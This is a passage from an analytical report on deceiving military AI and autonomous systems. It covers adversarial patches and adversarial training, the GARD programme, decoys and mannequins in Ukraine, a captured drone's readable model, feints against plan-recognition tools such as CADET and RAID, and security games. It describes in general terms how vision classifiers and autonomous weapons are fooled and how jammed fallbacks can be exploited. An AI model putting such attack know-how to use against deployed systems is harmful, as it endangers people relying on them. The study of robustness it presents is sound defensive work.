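The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training. For each training picture, a program searches for a small change that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible, then adjusts the model to give the right answer on the altered picture. The process repeats many times as both the model and the changes evolve. In symbols, if θ stands for the model's settings, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and δ for the change, the aim is to:

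choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε

This is the minimax rule from the convoy example, with δ in place of the ambusher's choice of road. It protects only against the changes the designer has considered. A model trained against tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone makes slightly larger changes or sticks a bright pattern on a lorry. Even within the limit ε, the search finds a damaging change but may miss the worst one, because finding it can take an impractical amount of computing.

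Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A model can gain accuracy from faint cues, such as a slight texture in the paint of a particular vehicle, but an attacker can alter these cues without making a visible change. A model trained this way has to rely less on them, so it loses some of the accuracy they provide. Ford and colleagues acknowledge this loss and argue only that the same training can improve accuracy on noisy or blurred pictures.

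Few other defences have lasted. Ford and colleagues reported hundreds of papers on defences since 2014, but knew of only one defence whose claimed robustness a third party had confirmed, a form of adversarial training. The failed defences included compressing the picture, removing noise from it, and resizing it at random before the model processed it. These methods clean up accidental damage, so they seemed likely to remove an attacker's changes as well.

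These defences failed partly because their designers tested them against attacks that did not account for the defence. Most attack programs calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer and use those effects to search for an error. Many defences disrupted that calculation, so the attacks found no errors even though the errors were still there. An attacker who knew of the defence could estimate the effects in another way, or search on a substitute model, as the attackers in RAND's image experiment did. Researchers have also beaten strong game-playing programs by searching for weaknesses in one particular opponent.

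The failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined did not make models any more accurate under random noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about them. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a defence works. Failing it is not conclusive either, because one hardened model for recognising handwritten digits resisted small attacks but was no more accurate under noise.

### What GARD tried

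DARPA took up this problem in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected models against specific attacks defined in advance. It wanted defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models were vulnerable. DARPA also described researchers as "increasingly pessimistic" because attacks seemed easier to design than defences (quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019).

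About 15 partners took part in the DARPA programme, including a team led by Intel and Georgia Tech that worked on what I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) calls "coherence techniques". The general idea is that the parts of a scene should make sense together and from one moment to the next. If a camera shows a lorry in one frame, a bird in the next and a lorry again in the third, something is wrong. This resembles the integrity check in a satellite receiver and has the same limit, because an attacker may be able to produce a false scene whose parts agree.

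Other partners built tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a set of photographs for studying printed patches, and examples of common defences in which developers can practise finding faults. The programme also expanded the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had begun. Armory lets researchers run a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario, according to DARPA (2021). This makes it easier to expose defences that work only in the designer's own scenario, which were one cause of the earlier failures.

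GARD's funding ended in 2024, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, claimed the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against printed patches and added noise. He gave no figures, and a state-of-the-art defence may still be too weak for combat.

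GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, was more modest in an interview on the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He did not expect anyone to find one defence that would be perfect forever, and he described a game of cat and mouse in which developers would share each new defence quickly. He also accepted that making a model more robust reduces its accuracy somewhat. He thought developers were getting better at defending models in practice, but that the theory still lagged behind.

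Draper compared this with encryption, where engineers can relate a key's length to the security it provides. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁶⁴ times as much guessing as a 64-bit one. Nobody can calculate in the same way how much harder a given amount of training makes it to fool a vision model. The army that buys the model therefore has to rely on tests, which cover only the attacks the testers think of.

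### Patches on real cars

Many early results came from digital pictures in which the attacker could change any pixel precisely. A printed patch has to work from different angles, in different light and after a camera has blurred its colours. Tests do not always reproduce these conditions. In GARD's seventh evaluation, researchers pasted patches digitally into pictures of simulated streets. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used similar scenes but placed the patches inside the simulated world, so the simulator drew them with everything else.

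A defence can also depend too much on what its designer expects a patch to look like. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compared several defences in simulated driving scenes. Two of them, which used a model trained to find patches and cut them out, removed patches with noisy patterns perfectly but missed a mosaic that resembled its surroundings. One of the two also covered too much of the picture, which made the vehicle harder to detect. Both had learned to find strange patterns, so the obvious response for an attacker is to use a patch that blends in with the scene.

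*ARMOR* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on physical objects. It tested a hardened detector on aerial views of cars with printed patches on their roofs. The results below show the detector's average confidence that a car was present, where 1 means complete confidence.

| Conditions | Detector | Without a patch | With a printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Undefended | 0.83 | 0.01 |
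| Side street | Hardened | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur | Undefended | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Motion blur | Hardened | 0.65 | 0.59 |

On the side street, hardening worked well and had no visible drawback. The patch almost eliminated the undefended detector's confidence but reduced the hardened detector's by less than a fifth. But under motion blur, an ordinary hazard for a camera on a moving drone, the hardened detector's confidence was much lower even for cars without a patch.

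The rule from the convoy example gives a rough idea of when that cost is worth paying. Under blur, hardening loses 0.27 of confidence on a clean car and gains 0.48 on a patched one. If confidence is a fair measure of usefulness, hardening pays when the share of cars with patches is greater than:

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.48) = 0.36

Patches would therefore have to be on more than a third of the cars. But a commander cares whether the system reports the vehicle, and confidence is only a stand-in for that. If the system reports anything that scores above 0.5, the average hardened score is high enough in every row of the table, though scores under blur varied so much that many individual pictures would fall below 0.5.

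The printed patches were not designed to defeat the hardened detector, so the physical test does not show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it. RAND's desert test also showed that a patch that works against a low camera may not work against a higher one. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, March 2025), which introduced DARPA's next programme on the subject, reported that nobody had yet demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings.

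### Using different sensors and fallback modes

Older methods of fault tolerance are still very useful if the designer applies them with an enemy in mind. Redundancy, for example, protects against chance because a second sensor makes failure less likely, but against an enemy it mainly increases the resources he needs for an attack.

A designer should choose a second sensor partly by how much it would cost the enemy to deceive it. If an inflatable launcher that fools a camera costs $5,000, and a heater that makes it fool a thermal sensor too costs $500, adding the thermal sensor makes deception only 10% more expensive, however reliable the sensor is. If a decoy that fools both the camera and a particular radar costs $50,000, the radar is the better addition, even if it breaks down more often. A second camera of the same type is a sensible precaution against a broken lens, but it adds almost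 nothing to the enemy's costs.

The way a machine combines its sensors also determines which trick is easier. If an armed drone treats an object as a launcher only when its camera and radar agree, the enemy has to fool both to make a decoy work, but he can hide a real launcher by defeating either one. If either sensor is enough to identify a launcher, he can make a decoy work by fooling one, but he has to defeat both to hide a real launcher. Random errors create a similar trade-off, and a designer can use each sensor's error rate to settle it. An enemy, however, will look at the rule and choose the easier trick. A surveillance drone might therefore report any disagreement between its sensors to a person, while a weapon might refuse to fire when its sensors disagree.

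Cross-checks work best when they compare measurements that an attacker would struggle to falsify together. A ship can compare its satellite position with radar echoes from a known coastline, because a spoofer on the satellite frequency does not affect the radar. It should also watch for small errors that persist in the same direction. An alarm that responds only to large errors will catch most broken sensors but can miss an attacker who adds error gradually.

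Fallback modes need the most rethinking. When a drone loses its satellite signal, it can continue on motion sensors alone. Suppose these have a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared. The position error after *t* seconds is:

½ × 0.01 × t²

The drone's position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. If the drone has only flown behind a hill, the signal will probably return before the error matters. A jammer can stay on for the whole flight, so a fallback that is good enough for a brief accidental loss of signal may be useless against an enemy. The drone needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, or it has to turn back before the error grows too large.

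The enemy may also want the machine to use its fallback. A vehicle's radio might switch to unauthenticated messages whenever the authenticated link fails, so that a commander can still reach the vehicle if a component breaks. But an enemy who cannot forge an authenticated message can jam that link, wait for the radio to switch and then send his own orders. A safer vehicle would ignore unauthenticated orders and follow the instructions it received before the link failed, although its own commander then couldn't redirect it after an accidental fault.

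## Does deception work against autonomous systems in the field?

Laboratory tests show that altered pictures can fool a trained model, but a report from a war often shows only that someone set up a decoy. An army that puts a dummy missile launcher in a field has tried to deceive the enemy. If a drone operator attacks the dummy, it has fooled a person. It has fooled an automated classifier, the software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories, only if that software identifies the dummy as a launcher without human help. In Ukraine there is plenty of evidence that both sides use decoys and some evidence that decoys fool people and radars, but hardly any about classifiers.

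### Decoy drones among armed ones

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones with armed ones in its long-range attacks. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves on its far side, where a reflective patch sends them back the way they came. The lens makes a light, cheap aircraft look much like an armed Shahed or Geran on radar.

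Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine, and links to a Ukrinform report in which Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, put the share at about 40%. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) counts around 36,400 long-range drones, decoys included, between January and June 2026. If decoys made up 40% to 50% of those drones, Russia launched about 14,600 to 18,200 of them.

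Andriy Cherniak, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence, told Reuters in 2024 that such decoys work. He said people on the ground could hardly distinguish one new type from an armed drone, so Ukraine had to shoot it down, which revealed the position of its air defences. Euro2day's *Ρωσικά drones με... ουκρανικές κάρτες SIM εντοπίζουν τις αεράμυνες*, which carried the Reuters report, describes another type with a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card for sending back pictures of the teams shooting at it. Both types could fly at 1,000 metres, out of range of machine guns.

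Cherniak's account is evidence that the decoys fooled observers and conventional sensors. They would presumably also fool a program that relied only on the strength of a radar echo, since the lens changes the echo itself. Cherniak did not describe a classifier that also used sound, heat or pictures, and the decoys might not fool one.

### Why a decoy can pay even when defenders recognise it

An exchange ratio compares what the defender spends because of a decoy with what the attacker spends on it. If a decoy costs *d*, an interceptor costs *m* and the defender fires one interceptor at a share *f* of the decoys, the ratio is:

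fm ÷ d

Above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker. Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500. Suppose Russia sends 100 decoys at $10,000 each, for a total of $1 million:

| Share of decoys the defender fires at | Cost with $500,000 missiles | Cost with $2,500 interceptor drones |
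|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $250,000 |
| 10% | $5 million | $25,000 |

The decoys pay for themselves against missiles even if the defenders recognise 90 of them in time. The attacker breaks even when the defenders fire missiles at just 2% of the decoys. Against interceptor drones, the attacker loses money even if the defenders never recognise a decoy, unless each decoy takes more than four interceptors to bring down. Maurin says Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors because of this imbalance.

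A decoy can draw fire even if the defenders doubt that it is armed. Let *r* be the probability that an approaching drone is armed, *H* the harm it would do if armed, and *m* the cost of the missile used to stop it. Firing is worthwhile if *rH* is greater than *m*. When half the drones are decoys, a $500,000 missile is worth firing at any drone that would do more than $1 million of damage if armed. A commander protecting a power station may know exactly how many decoys are in the raid and still have to shoot at them, because he can't tell which drones they are.

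Decoys also matter when interceptors run short. Suppose 50 armed drones attack a city that has 60 interceptors that never miss. The defenders can shoot them all down. If the attacker adds 50 decoys that the defenders can't distinguish from armed drones, they can shoot down only 60 of the 100. On average, 30 of those 60 are armed, so 20 armed drones get through. If the defenders can recognise half of the decoys, they face only 75 possible threats and can stop 80% of the armed drones on average, so ten get through.

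This makes the published results of air raids hard to interpret. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, found that less than 6% of Russian drones had hit a discernible target since the end of July. But a decoy can serve its purpose by drawing a missile, without hitting anything. If half the drones were decoys, and none of them counted as a hit, the rate for armed drones could have been almost 12%. Interception rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. UNIAN's *Росія змінила тактику ударів по Україні* (2026) reports that Russia launched 133 drones, including Gerberas and Parodiyas, on the night before 13 August 2026, and that Ukraine shot down or suppressed 111 of them. That is an interception rate of 83%, but the total does not show how many of the 111 were armed.

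Russia launched around 350 of its jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Censor.NET, after Ukraine had greatly increased its use of interceptor drones. UNIAN reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, thinks Russia may use these drones to overload Ukraine's defences before ballistic missiles arrive. If so, armed drones are now partly serving as decoys.

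### Ukraine's own decoys

Ukraine has tried to impose similar costs on Russia. According to Maurin, the Ukrainian company OM Defence System makes the Spectr, a long-range decoy drone meant to exhaust Russian air defences. Online.UA's *AFU found a way to outwit the Russian army at the front* reports that one volunteer group built more than 200 mock launchers for the Stugna anti-tank missile and two mock D-20 howitzers in a year. Actualno's *"Великата" руска армия мами украинците с пластмасови манекени* (2024) also reports mock aircraft at airfields in Kryvyi Rih and Odesa, and wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher.

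These numbers count the dummies people built and don't measure how often the enemy attacked them. In June 2025, Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті* reported one such attack, in which a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, struck a mock Leopard tank in Ukraine's Sumy region. An operator normally chooses a Lancet's target on a screen, so the dummy most likely fooled a person.

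### The mannequins of autumn 2026

A more direct attempt to fool software may have begun in autumn 2026, when Russian forces placed mock firing positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) describes photographs of pickup trucks carrying dummy machine guns and mannequins in helmets and camouflage. The trucks imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Obozrevatel's *Оккупанты устанавливают возле дорог макеты огневых групп* (2026) describes a video of three such vehicles on one short stretch of road.

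Russia had reason to try this because Ukraine had intensified its attacks since May on lorries and fuel tankers on the R-280 highway to Crimea, and the real mobile teams had not protected them well enough. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) cites Russian military bloggers who say that Ukraine attacks the road with American Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets by themselves.

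But the claim that the mannequins are meant for such drones is a guess. The pro-war Russian channel quoted in The Moscow Times said only that the positions were there to distract Ukrainian attack drones, and that it was hard to tell how well they worked. The AI explanation came from Exilenova+, a Ukrainian monitoring channel, and Focus' *Манекены в боевой экипировке у дорог* (2026) quotes the analysts as saying it was "probably" the reason. Several news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same few channels, so they don't independently confirm it. UNN concludes that there is no reliable data on the tactic's effectiveness.

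Russian forces were also using mannequins before they had much reason to worry about autonomous drones. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* summarizes an October 2024 Telegraph report on mannequins placed to attract first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British research institute, suggested they could also make pilots doubt whether they had the right target, since Russian soldiers often play dead when a drone appears. In June 2025 Exilenova+ itself described mannequins as a trick against drone operators. The roadside mannequins could be meant to fool operators, software or both. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026) suggests they might also mislead reconnaissance or make attackers reveal themselves.

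### A developer's answer

Maksym Savanevsky, communications director of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told LB.ua in October 2026 that dummies are useful in some situations but are not a general defence against autonomous systems. Developers can retrain a model fairly quickly, he said, and attackers scout the area in advance. He also claimed that good automated detection recognises objects much better than people do. He gave no figures, and his employer has a commercial interest in autonomy. The Fourth Law makes a drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

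Savanevsky argued that an operator has the same problem as an autonomous drone when one real vehicle stands among nine dummies. That is true if the camera cannot show any difference between the real vehicle and the dummies, but then retraining can't help either. An attacker who destroys one vehicle per drone, in random order, will need an average of (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 drones to hit the real one, which is 4.5 more than without the dummies. Retraining helps only if the dummies differ from real vehicles in a way that a sensor can detect. For example, a mannequin that never moves should be easy to recognise in a long enough video.

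Maurin similarly suggests that a decoy might fool a classifier at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. He has not observed this.

### The Marines who fooled a detector

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes Marines fooling an automated detector in a test rather than in combat. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that engineers spent six days training the system to detect Marines walking around. The Marines then had to approach it from a distance and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

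A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling inside a cardboard box, but the system had learned to recognize people walking, and the Marines did not look like that. A trick that would never fool a person can fool a classifier, while software with a heat sensor may easily identify as a decoy a mannequin that fools a tired pilot. The record of what has deceived soldiers and pilots in Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to what would deceive autonomous systems.

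The story is one official's recollection of one day. The system had little training, and the Marines had spent a week around it. Without knowing how often it missed Marines who walked normally, nobody can tell how much the tricks helped. Eight attempts are also very few. Even if they were independent, a system that caught such tricks 31% of the time would miss all eight in about one test in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Training it on pictures of moving boxes would probably fix that weakness, but not others the Marines might find.

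### The Zaporizhzhia strike and the software in the wreckage

The Marines found weaknesses by experimenting on the system. An enemy who captures a copy can do the same. Ukraine may have had that opportunity after the Russian strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station on 6 July 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators sent the Molniya drone towards a petrol station, and the onboard software that chose the final target had been trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three. An ordinary obstacle, not deception, stopped it from reaching its target.

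Investigators inferred that the drone was autonomous partly because it belonged to a group of about six that gave off no radio traffic. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, such drones also had no antennas for remote control and carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. This evidence comes from one side in the war, but the pieces support each other. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

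The investigators could read the files because nobody had encrypted them, as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports. Defenders can learn from a list of targets what to hide or imitate, and from the terrain pictures which approaches the drone was prepared for. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They may have got the idea from the code, though they could also have guessed that a drone attacking a petrol station would look for its tanks.

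A working copy of the trained model would be even more useful, because the defender could experiment with it. Suppose he wants to know whether a cover reduces the chance that a drone recognises a tank from 50% to 30%. Without the model, he would have to observe about 90 attacks on covered tanks and another 90 on uncovered ones to detect that difference reliably. With it, he can photograph the tanks and run the pictures through the model in an afternoon, without casualties and without revealing to the enemy which covers he has tried. The results will apply to every drone that carries the same model.

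The same is true of other equipment that an enemy can study for long enough. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, says that years of fighting have revealed most of the secrets of Russia's air defences, which makes them easier to defeat. He says in La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* that Ukraine has used this knowledge to find gaps in them.

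Tricks that fool a captured copy of the model may not work in the field, because Russia may have retrained the model since July and a still photograph differs from what a fast, shaking camera records. A copy isn't essential either, since an attacker in RAND's image experiment did almost as much damage using a substitute model. The published accounts of the Zaporizhzhia drone describe investigators reading its files, but not testing tricks on its model.

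Encrypting a drone's model would make it harder for an enemy to study after capture. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so the key must be on board during the flight, and the drone would have to erase it reliably in a crash. Giving different batches of drones different models would limit what the enemy learns from one wreck. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except its key, and they can replace a stolen key. A vision model has no such separate secret, so its designer has to plan for an enemy who has studied all of it.

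### The missing measurements

To find out whether the roadside mannequins work, someone would have to record how often autonomous drones had a mannequin or a real gun team in view, and how often they attacked each. If the drones attack 20% of the mannequins and 20% of the real teams, the software can't tell the two apart, even though the drones leave most of the mannequins alone.

The record would also have to show whether a pilot or a program chose each target. A photograph of a burnt mannequin doesn't show this, and both sides prefer to publish their successes. Data from autonomous attacks should exist, since, according to Tom's Hardware, Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. But neither side can easily calculate the rate alone, because the Ukrainians hold the drones' records and the Russians know where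 they put the mannequins.

Even a reliable rate would soon go out of date. If Savanevsky is right about retraining, mannequins might work well in their first week and hardly at all a month later, and an average over both periods would hide the change. Each measurement would therefore need a date and the software version of the drone involved. A fall in the number of lorries lost on the R-280 would not be enough to show that the mannequins worked, because Ukraine might have moved its drones to another road.

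## Can machines anticipate an enemy's plans?

An enemy can use decoys to mislead a machine about what an object is, and feints to mislead it about what the enemy will do next. A feint therefore targets plan recognition, which means inferring an actor's goal and next steps from observed actions.

### What a feint does to the evidence

Suppose a commander expects an attack from either the north or the south and considers the two equally likely. If the attack is coming from the north, his drone will see vehicle tracks there 80% of the time. If it is coming from the south, the drone will still see tracks in the north 20% of the time, perhaps because a supply lorry has passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a northern attack once the drone has seen tracks:

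(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose that an enemy heading south sends a few vehicles to make tracks in the north three times in four, and that the drone sees these tracks 80% of the time too. The chance of seeing northern tracks before a southern attack rises to:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

The same tracks now give a much weaker answer:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.55

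If the commander sends his reserve north when he sees tracks and south when he doesn't, it will be in the right place 80% of the time against an enemy who never feints, but only 57.5% of the time against this one, little better than a coin toss.

A second sign may not help much if the enemy can fake both. Suppose the commander also listens for radio traffic in the north, which is as informative as the tracks and independent of them. Without feints, the two signs together raise the chance of a northern attack to 94%. But if the vehicles that make the false tracks also transmit false messages, the chance is only 57%.

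These answers depend on the figure of three in four, which no sensor can measure. The enemy decides how often to feint based on what he expects the commander to believe. A feint is worth the fuel only if he expects the commander to trust the tracks. Otherwise, he may as well keep his vehicles together. But once he stops feinting, the tracks are reliable again, and a commander who still ignores them leaves the north open. To estimate how often the enemy feints, the commander therefore has to guess what the enemy expects him to believe.

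### CADET and the three-step chain

A practical program has to stop this chain of guesses somewhere. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, was an aid for planning US Army ground operations, and its designers stopped the chain after three steps. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how a commander gave CADET a sketch and a short statement of his idea, usually containing two to 20 main tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET expanded these into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses.

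The planning program dealt with the enemy through a staff method called action, reaction and counteraction. For example, a battalion may have to pass through the lines of a friendly unit before it attacks, which exposes both to artillery. A rule attached to this action added an enemy bombardment to the plan if enemy guns were within range. A rule attached to the bombardment then assigned any friendly units that could locate the guns and fire back at them. The chain stopped there because Kott and colleagues found that further steps added detail without making the plan more useful, since by then it was too uncertain whether the enemy would react as expected.

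CADET answered each action with the replies that experts had written into its rules, rather than comparing alternative moves as a chess program does. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a reaction chosen this way might leave the enemy badly exposed to a counteraction. An intelligent enemy would avoid that reaction, so a large part of the plan would be wrong.

The researchers tested CADET by having it plan five brigade attacks that Army staffs had already planned by hand. A retired officer then changed or deleted 2% to 3% of the entries in CADET's plans. Nine officers, most on active duty, graded the plans without knowing whether a staff or CADET had produced them. Each of the nine saw four plans, all from different scenarios. To disguise the plans' origins, the researchers tidied some of the human plans to look machine-made and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's.

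CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4 on a scale where 5 meant the usual quality of Army plans. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, excluding the time spent entering the commander's sketch, compared with an estimated 16 for a human staff.

The evidence that CADET saved time is much stronger than the evidence that its plans were as good as human ones. Nine judges each reviewed four plans, which gave about 18 reviews per side, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2. A test of that size would usually miss a real difference of one point. Appearance also seems to have affected the grades. Human plans averaged 4.4 overall but 3.9 in their original style, so the tidied ones must have averaged about 4.9. That gap of about one point is roughly five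 times the gap between CADET and the human staff.

The Army also tried CADET as part of a set of planning aids at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, with two teams of eight officers. The team with the aids finished much faster and produced plans of similar quality. Some officers had feared that software would make plans predictable to an enemy, but observers saw no sign that it encouraged formulaic planning.

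Kott and Ownby call CADET's apparent foresight largely an illusion, although the judges in the blind test never felt that it paid too little attention to the enemy. CADET had no look-ahead. It worked backwards from the main events in the commander's outline, so its plans contained early preparations for enemy actions and seemed to anticipate them. It also didn't reason about deception. If a feint had convinced its user that the attack would come from the north, CADET would have quickly produced a plan for an attack from the north. The blind test could not reveal this weakness, because the officers only read the plans and nobody fought against them.

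### RAID and the live opponents

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme tried to supply what CADET lacked. It ran from 2004 to 2008, according to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015), and focused on infantry fighting guerrillas in a city. One part of the software predicted the enemy's movements and suggested responses, while another looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces.

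Kott and Ownby describe a way to test for deception by asking which false belief would help the enemy most if the friendly side accepted it. In the example of the two attacks, suppose that an attack from the south does 10 units of harm if the reserve is in the north, an attack from the north does four if the reserve is in the south, and neither does any harm if the reserve is in the right place. The enemy then gains 10 units from a false belief in a northern attack, compared with four from a false belief in a southern one. Tracks in the north therefore deserve more suspicion than tracks in the south would.

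After seeing the northern tracks, the commander puts the chance of a northern attack at 55%. The expected harm from each choice is:

send the reserve north: 0.45 × 10 = 4.5

send the reserve south: 0.55 × 4 = 2.2

The most likely enemy action may not be the most dangerous one, so RAID reported both. For example, a commander may need to send forces south, where an attack would do more damage, even though the enemy is more likely to attack in the north. Real enemies do not always make their best move, so RAID also tried to estimate the mood of enemy teams. In one game, it labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly. The commander left the flank as it was and kept advancing, and the team never attacked.

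*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005 in which live players fought battles in an Army combat simulation. Five experienced wargamers commanded 20 small enemy teams in part of a city. The friendly commander had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles. He fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The enemy players did not know which they were facing and, when asked afterwards, could not tell.

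The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. In the second experiment, he averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. These results are encouraging but weak evidence. If RAID and the staff were equally good, he would still score higher with RAID in at least 11 of 18 pairs about 24% of the time. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81% for the difference in points, well below the customary 95%.

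RAID predicted where enemy teams would be up to 30 minutes later with about half the staff's average error. It was less successful at detecting deception, identifying four of the enemy players' nine attempted feints, while the staff identified three. RAID missed the other five even though both sides could see every unit's position throughout the games. These counts don't show how often RAID or the staff mistook a genuine movement for a feint.

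In later games, the friendly side began with information on only 20% to 25% of the opposing force, and the enemy could use ambushes and concealment. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, measured how well RAID and the staff estimated the enemy's current positions. They drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the real positions. The radius was 50 metres or less for 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the staff's.

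Kott and Milks compared RAID with people because its raw error depends heavily on how well the enemy hides. Almost any program will look good against an enemy who hides badly. The comparison largely removes this problem but has others. RAID recorded an estimate every minute, while the staff produced a new one about every 15 minutes, so some of the staff's estimates may have been out of date. For both RAID and the staff, the measure also ignores the half of the enemy force they located worst, which may include the best-hidden teams. It also measures how well they located hidden fighters, not whether they knew what those fighters planned to do.

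The Army tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. As of 2007, it planned to add the technology to an experimental version of its main intelligence system to assess its value.

### Patrols that do not need a prediction

A defender who does not know which target an attacker has chosen may still be able to schedule guards so that no target is a good choice for the attacker. Researchers call such problems security games. The defender sets the probability of guarding each target, and the attacker watches for as long as he likes before picking the target that suits him best. A computer searches for the probabilities that leave the defender best off after the attacker's choice, then uses them to draw each day's schedule at random.

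Security games are among the few forms of adversarial reasoning with a long record of everyday use. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on them to place checkpoints on its approach roads and send dog teams to its terminals. The US Coast Guard adopted another in 2011 for its patrols of Boston harbour. Researchers at the University of Southern California developed both. The Coast Guard's program used a quantal response model, which allows for mistakes by the attacker.

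The evidence that these schedules deter attackers is indirect, because real attacks on airports and harbours are too rare for anyone to count how many the schedules prevented. The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after the change, and a team that played the attacker judged the new patrols a better deterrent.

A security game can also use a model of what the enemy wants, and a small example shows when that is worth the risk. Suppose one dog team guards two terminals. If the team is elsewhere, an attack does 10 units of harm at the large terminal and 4 at the small one. Against an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, the team should spend 71% of its time at the large terminal, which limits the expected harm to about 2.9 units whichever terminal he attacks.

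But suppose the defender believes that this attacker wants publicity and would value a success at either terminal equally. The team can then spend just over half its time at the large terminal. The attacker will prefer the small one, where he does about 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of harm. If the defender is wrong and the attacker wants to do the most harm, he will strike the large terminal and do about 0.5 × 10 = 5. Let *r* be the probability that the defender has read the attacker correctly. Relying on the model is better than the cautious schedule if:

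2r + 5(1 − r) < 2.9, hence r > 0.7

The defender should therefore rely on her view of the attacker only if she is at least 70% sure of it. Otherwise she does better by preparing for the worst reply.

### Self-play and what it can miss

An airport has a limited number of terminals and gates, so a computer can work through the possibilities. Many contests have far too many possibilities for that, so programs often learn through self-play, in which a program plays a huge number of games against copies of itself and adjusts its choices based on the results. Self-play has produced programs that play the board game Go far better than any person.

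A program can break even against copies of itself and still have a serious weakness. Suppose it plays rock, paper, scissors, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of itself, it wins as often as it loses. But an opponent who always plays paper will win 50% of the games and lose 25%. That is the best possible reply, so the program's exploitability, the margin by which the best reply beats it, is 25 percentage points.

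Nobody can calculate the exact best strategy against a strong Go program, but researchers can train an attacker to look for a good one. The attacker's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, so even if this attacker fails, another may succeed.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

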